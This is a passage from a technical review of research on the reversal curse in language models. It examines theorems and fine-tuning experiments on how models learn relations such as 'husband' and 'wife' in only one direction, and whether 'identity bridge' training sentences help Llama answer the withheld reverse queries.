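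Zhu, Huang and colleagues also prove a version for random vectors that are nearly perpendicular to each other. If L is the average loss on the training data and L_rev is the loss on the withheld reversal, then at every time t

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε,

where ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors are long enough. With ε = 0.01, for example, the training loss could fall to a thousandth of its initial value while the reversal loss stayed above 93% of its own. The proof needs extremely long vectors, with more than ten quadrillion entries even for ten pairs in a vocabulary of 20 tokens. In experiments, the same failure occurred with far shorter ones.

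Zhu, Huang and colleagues' theorem for a one-layer transformer concerns three-token sentences made up of a name, a relation word and another name. The model learns the trained direction almost perfectly, while the probability of the withheld answer never rises above 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size. They assume that the last token the model reads, here the relation word, does not attend to itself, so the model predicts the answer from the first name alone. The theorem therefore isolates the effect of name order, but no number of two-way examples could have taught this model how the relation words pair up.

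Real transformers have more ways to use the relation word, so Zhu, Huang and colleagues trained a 24-layer one from scratch on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in only one. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess on the 60 missing reversed sentences. Changing the number of layers, vocabulary size or name length made no difference. They used strong weight decay. At their learning rate, it shrank each weight by 0.9% per step, about 30 times as much as a setting of 1 did in Kim and colleagues' training. This supports the finding from the family models that strong weight decay alone is not enough. Each name in these data has only one partner and one relation, which may make the model less likely to learn a shared representation than if it were trained on the family documents.

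Zhu, Huang and colleagues warn that a training objective treating both orders alike might teach a model to write "tall is John" after training on "John is tall".

### A symmetric relation with two-way examples

The 24-layer experiments use a pair of inverse relation tokens. For a symmetric relation, Zhu, Huang and colleagues give only a proof, in an appendix. It uses sentences of the form "A is the friend of B", with two tokens for the relation and one for each name. Some pairs appear in both directions and others in only one, so the model could in principle learn that friendship is symmetric. As with inverse relations, the probability of the correct answer in the trained direction approaches 1, while that of the withheld answer stays at or below 1/M.

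As with the friends and spouses in the GPT-style models, a missing inverse word cannot be the cause.

With two relation tokens, the model can attend to one of them as well as to the name. To handle this, the proof treats the weights for each answer as if training could adjust them separately, which is accurate only if the model attends very little to the relation token. But the conclusion doesn't seem to depend on this simplification. In the training data, B never comes before a name the model has to predict, so row B never changes. The row for the relation token does change, but each step raises the entry for a name that is the answer to a training sentence and lowers all the others. A is never an answer, so attention to the relation can only make A less likely.

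The proof is still about a model that adds separate contributions from the name and the relation word. It does not rule out that a deeper model with learned vectors could reverse "friend of" after enough two-way examples.

### The one-layer model with added sentences

Ma and colleagues call the added sentences an "identity bridge". Earlier work had used them to help models combine two facts. Their one-layer model reads a name s and a relation r, gives each half of its attention, and scores the possible answers with

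½Wz_s + ½Wz_r,

where z_s and z_r are the fixed vectors for the name and the relation. As in the lookup table, each name's vector has a single 1. The vector for "wife" is the negative of the vector for "husband", and the vector for the identity relation, "name", is zero.

The opposite vectors are meant to represent what a model has already learned about inverse words in pretraining. The theorem therefore assumes that the model knows "wife" is the inverse of "husband", without explaining how it learned this, and is about whether the model can get from Bob to Alice.

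The main difference from the 2024 model is that W is the product of two trained matrices, W = W_O W_Vᵀ. The product can represent the same lookup tables, but training tends to produce a different one. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) describes how gradient descent on two factors, unlike gradient descent on the matrix itself, often favours a product with a low *nuclear norm*. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be low when a few shared patterns account for most of the matrix.

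Ma and colleagues use a related result for their own model. As training continues, the direction of the weights approaches a solution that gives every correct answer a score at least 1 higher than every wrong one, while keeping the nuclear norm as small as possible. They then prove two theorems, each on the assumption that there is only one best solution:

- After training on forward facts alone, a reverse query gives the right wife and every other wife exactly the same score.
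- After training on forward facts and identity sentences, the right wife scores higher than every other name.

### The weights for two couples

Suppose that Alice is married to Bob and Carol to Dave. The part of W that deals with names has four blocks, one for each combination of reading a wife's or husband's name and producing a wife's or husband's name. The important quantity in each block is how much more it raises the score of the right name than that of the wrong name of the same sex. For example, reading "Bob" raises Alice's score by g more than Carol's. By symmetry, reading "Dave" raises Carol's score by g more than Alice's.

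| Value | Model reads | Model produces | Sentence that trains it | Forward facts alone | With identity sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l | Alice | Bob rather than Dave | The husband of Alice is Bob | 1 | at least 1 |
| f | Alice | Alice rather than Carol | The name of Alice is Alice | 0 | at least 1 |
| m | Bob | Bob rather than Dave | The name of Bob is Bob | 0 | at least 1 |
| g | Bob | Alice rather than Carol | none | 0 | above 0 |

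These four values contribute

√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

to the nuclear norm. With forward facts alone, only l has to be at least 1. The cheapest solution sets the other three to zero, and the contribution is 1. Bob's name then favours neither Alice nor Carol, which gives the zero margin in the first theorem. The model does rank both wives above both husbands, because the vector for "wife" is the opposite of the one for "husband", but it can only guess which wife is Bob's.

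The identity sentences also require f and m to be at least 1. If f, l and m are all 1, then f, l, m and g together contribute √5, or about 2.24, to the norm when g is 0, but only 2 when g is 1. The contribution is smaller when g is 1 because four equal values form a single pattern, which three ones and a zero do not. Other terms in the norm partly offset this reduction, but Ma and colleagues prove that g always ends up above zero.

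The two factors of W also suggest an intuitive explanation. They give each name one vector for reading and another for producing. A name scores highly if its producing vector points in a similar direction to the vector for what the model has read. Training on the forward fact brings Alice's reading vector closer to Bob's producing vector. "The name of Alice is Alice" aligns Alice's two vectors, and "The name of Bob is Bob" aligns Bob's. Together, these changes indirectly bring Bob's reading vector closer to Alice's producing vector, which helps the model answer the reverse query. This explanation is consistent with Wang and Sun's.

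The same sentences would not help if W were a single trained matrix that started at zero. "The name of Bob is Bob" would raise Bob's score after his own name and lower Alice's and Carol's equally, so the model would still not score Alice above Carol.

For Alice to be the answer, she must also score higher than Bob, although the identity sentences have taught the model to produce "Bob" after "Bob". To complete "The husband of Alice is", the model has to overcome its tendency to repeat "Alice", so it learns that "husband" raises husbands' names above wives' names. Since "wife" has the opposite vector, it raises wives' names above husbands' names, which lets Alice score higher than Bob.

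Ma and colleagues checked the theory by training the one-layer model on ten pairs. Without the identity sentences, its performance on reverse queries barely changed during training. With them, it learned to answer all ten, and its weights had the predicted blocks.

### Tests on Llama

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 husband-wife pairs and, in a separate test, 100 parent-child pairs. They paired real first names at random and gave each person exactly one partner. Because no pair appeared in both directions, this is a test on a held-out relation, although Llama had probably learned from its original training that "husband" and "wife" go together.

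The successful training set does not use the wording from the theorem. Ma and colleagues compared two versions:

| Purpose | Plain wording | Reworded version |
|---|---|---|
| State the fact | The husband of Alice is Bob | The name of Alice's husband is Bob |
| Map Alice to herself | The name of Alice is Alice | The wife of Alice's husband is Alice |
| Map Bob to himself | The name of Bob is Bob | The name of Bob is Bob |

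In both cases the test was to complete "The wife of Bob is".

With forward facts alone, accuracy on reverse queries stayed near 0% for both kinds of pair. With the reworded sentences and each forward fact repeated six times, accuracy rose to about 50% for both. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reported 40%. Random guessing among 100 names would give 1%.

Ma and colleagues describe this as the first method to work for autoregressive language models without changing the training paradigm or reversing the training data. Kim and colleagues' best family models had already answered withheld reverse queries in 2025, but with the help of two-way examples. Ma and colleagues' new result shows that a pretrained model can answer such queries without two-way examples.

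With the plain wording, "The name of Alice is Alice", Llama never learned to answer the reverse queries, even though the theory treats the two versions as equivalent. This rules out one simple explanation for the reworded version's success, that the model only needed practice at producing wives' names, because the plain wording gives that practice too.

In the theory, the versions are equivalent because the vector for "name" is the average of the vectors for "husband" and "wife", and that average is zero if the two are opposites. There is no reason to expect Llama to represent "name" this way. Llama may also complete "The name of Alice is" by copying, which would change little about how it represents Alice. The success on Llama therefore supports the reworded recipe, but gives only limited support to the theorem that inspired it.

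### Whether the reworded sentence gives away the answer

The sentence "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" does not mention Bob, and it would be the same if Alice had married Dave. So although it contains the word "wife" and ends with the name that the reverse query asks for, a model trained only on such sentences could not learn who Bob's wife is. The link between the two names has to come from the forward fact, which always puts Alice first.

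The sentence does, however, make the inference easier, because it is an instance of the rule connecting the two relation words, which is that the wife of someone's husband is that same person. In other experiments, a model had to learn this rule from two-way examples or during pretraining. Here the training data contain 100 instances of it, one for each couple.

The sentence also has almost the same form as the answer. Replacing "Alice's husband" with "Bob" gives the withheld statement, "The wife of Bob is Alice". The other training sentence, "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", establishes that the description and the name refer to the same man. The model therefore has to apply something it has learned about a description to the name of the person described.

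Ma and colleagues describe the task similarly and compare it to another kind of inference. Suppose a model learns that John lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that Mike lives in Japan. It may infer that Mike speaks Japanese too. In the marriage data, "Alice's husband" corresponds to John and "Bob" to Mike. They share a name, as John and Mike share a country, and the model has to infer that the first one's wife, Alice, is also Bob's wife. This kind of inference can be wrong, because Mike may live in Japan without speaking Japanese. The inference about Bob is valid only because he and Alice's husband are the same person, and the tests do not show whether Llama distinguishes the two cases.

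The added sentences do not leak the fact itself, but they supply the inverse rule and much of the form of the answer. One could measure how much this matters by adding "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" for only half of the couples and testing the model on the others. It should succeed on those if it has learned a general rule, but fail if each woman needs a sentence of her own.

The method also requires whoever writes the sentences to know that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", and the relation has to be one to one. For parents, the corresponding sentence would be "The child of Alice's parent is Alice", which is misleading if Alice has a brother. This problem would arise with real celebrities and their parents, though not with the invented pairs.

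### Copying, name length and weight decay

A model can complete the reworded sentence without any knowledge of marriage, by repeating the name that follows "the wife of". Ma and colleagues measured this shortcut by checking how often the model completed "The wife of Bob is" with "Bob". Within a few training steps, it did so nearly 100% of the time under every version of the data. The rate then fell to about 10% within the first 200 steps and slowly rose again, reaching about 60% with the plain wording.

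Repeating the forward facts helps because they are the only training sentences that the model cannot complete by copying a name. Copying works for two thirds of the training examples if each sentence appears once, but for only a quarter if the forward fact appears six times. Accuracy on reverse queries was highest with six repetitions. Ma and colleagues regard the remaining shortcut as the method's main limitation and say it is hard to remove.

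The length of the names had an even larger effect:

| Type of name | Example | Tokens | Reverse accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 34 | 1 | nearly 100% |
| Ordinary name | Sophia | 2 | about 50% |
| Long name | Catalina | 3 | about 10% |

Longer names give the model more chances to make a mistake, but this does not explain the whole decline. If a two-token name is right half the time because each token independently has a 71% chance of being right, a three-token name should be right about 35% of the time. The numbers also differ from the names in more than length, since "34" probably appears in very different contexts from "Sophia" in Llama's training data. The comparison between the two kinds of real name is more reliable, and it suggests that the method would have difficulty with full names such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

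Wang and Sun's models also reversed facts about single units but failed with two-part names. The 24-layer models that Zhu, Huang and colleagues trained from scratch failed even with one-token names, so having a single token is not sufficient for reversal.

Weight decay also affected accuracy on husbands and wives:

| Weight decay | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
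| Reverse accuracy | 12% | 50% | 48% | 55% | 43% | 42% | 33% |

The paper's text gives 0.25 as an example of too low a value, but the table shows a sharp drop only at 0.15. The theory suggests a reason why weight decay might help. For any product W_O W_Vᵀ, the smallest possible value of ½(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²) is the product's nuclear norm, so penalizing large weights in the factors also favours a low nuclear norm. But too much weight decay may make the facts themselves harder to learn.

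Ma and colleagues used 0.30 in their main experiments, the value with the highest accuracy on the test questions, and searched over six learning rates. They do not mention using a separate set of questions to choose these values, so the 50% may be slightly too high. They also kept all the sentences about a couple in the same training batch, which may have helped the model connect them, but they do not report a run without this. Neither the tuning nor the batching could plausibly account for a rise from zero to 50%.

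### Why the proof does not cover symmetric relations

Ma and colleagues tested two pairs of inverse relations but no symmetric relations. Judging from their equations, their proof does not carry over to symmetric relations such as "spouse", though they do not report this themselves.

The proof assumes that a relation and its inverse have opposite vectors (z_inverse = −z_forward). A symmetric relation is its own inverse, so its vector must equal its own negative, which means it must be zero. But zero is already the vector for "name", so the model receives the same input for "spouse of Alice" and "name of Alice". It cannot answer "Bob" to one and "Alice" to the other, as training requires, so the solution that the theorem describes does not exist.

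Ma and colleagues justify the reworded sentences with a more general result, which allows any vectors for the two relations as long as the vector for "name" is their average. The problem remains, because the average of two equal vectors is the same vector, so "spouse" and "name" again become indistinguishable.

Giving "spouse" and "name" unrelated vectors would make the inputs different, but the one-layer model would still fail. Let d be Bob's score minus Alice's. Since the model simply adds the contributions of the name and the relation, d for "spouse of Bob" must equal

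d(name of Bob) + d(spouse of Alice) − d(name of Alice).

With a margin of at least 1 for every training sentence, the values are:

| Input | Right answer | d |
|---|---|---|
| Name of Alice | Alice | −1 or lower |
| Name of Bob | Bob | 1 or higher |
| Spouse of Alice | Bob | 1 or higher |
| Spouse of Bob (withheld) | Alice | 3 or higher |

The last value should be negative, but it has to be at least 3, so a one-layer model that has learned all three training sentences must score Bob above Alice as Bob's spouse. To complete "spouse of Alice" correctly, it has to learn that "spouse" raises Bob's score relative to Alice's, and the word has the same effect when the name is Bob's. An inverse pair avoids this because "wife" is a separate word that can raise the wives' scores.

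Training on marriages stated in both directions would not help either. The same calculation applies to every couple, so the model could not even memorise both directions of a marriage along with the sentences that map each spouse to themselves. The right answer is the person mentioned for "name" and the other person for "spouse", and a sum of separate contributions cannot express this rule.

A model with more layers can combine the name and the relation before choosing an answer, so it doesn't follow from the argument that Llama would fail on marriages described with "spouse". The reworded sentence has a natural counterpart, "The spouse of Alice's spouse is Alice", and the model could learn to treat "Alice's spouse" as another way to refer to Bob. Testing this would only require changing words in the existing data. The method would be less suitable for "friend", because a friend of Alice's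 friend is often someone other than Alice.

The conflict is even more direct for identity statements. Mapping Daphne Barrington to herself in the same words as the fact would give "Daphne Barrington is Daphne Barrington". This begins like "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", so the model would have to learn two different continuations of the same text. A separate phrase such as "the name of" would avoid the conflict, but Ma and colleagues did not test any descriptions of this kind.
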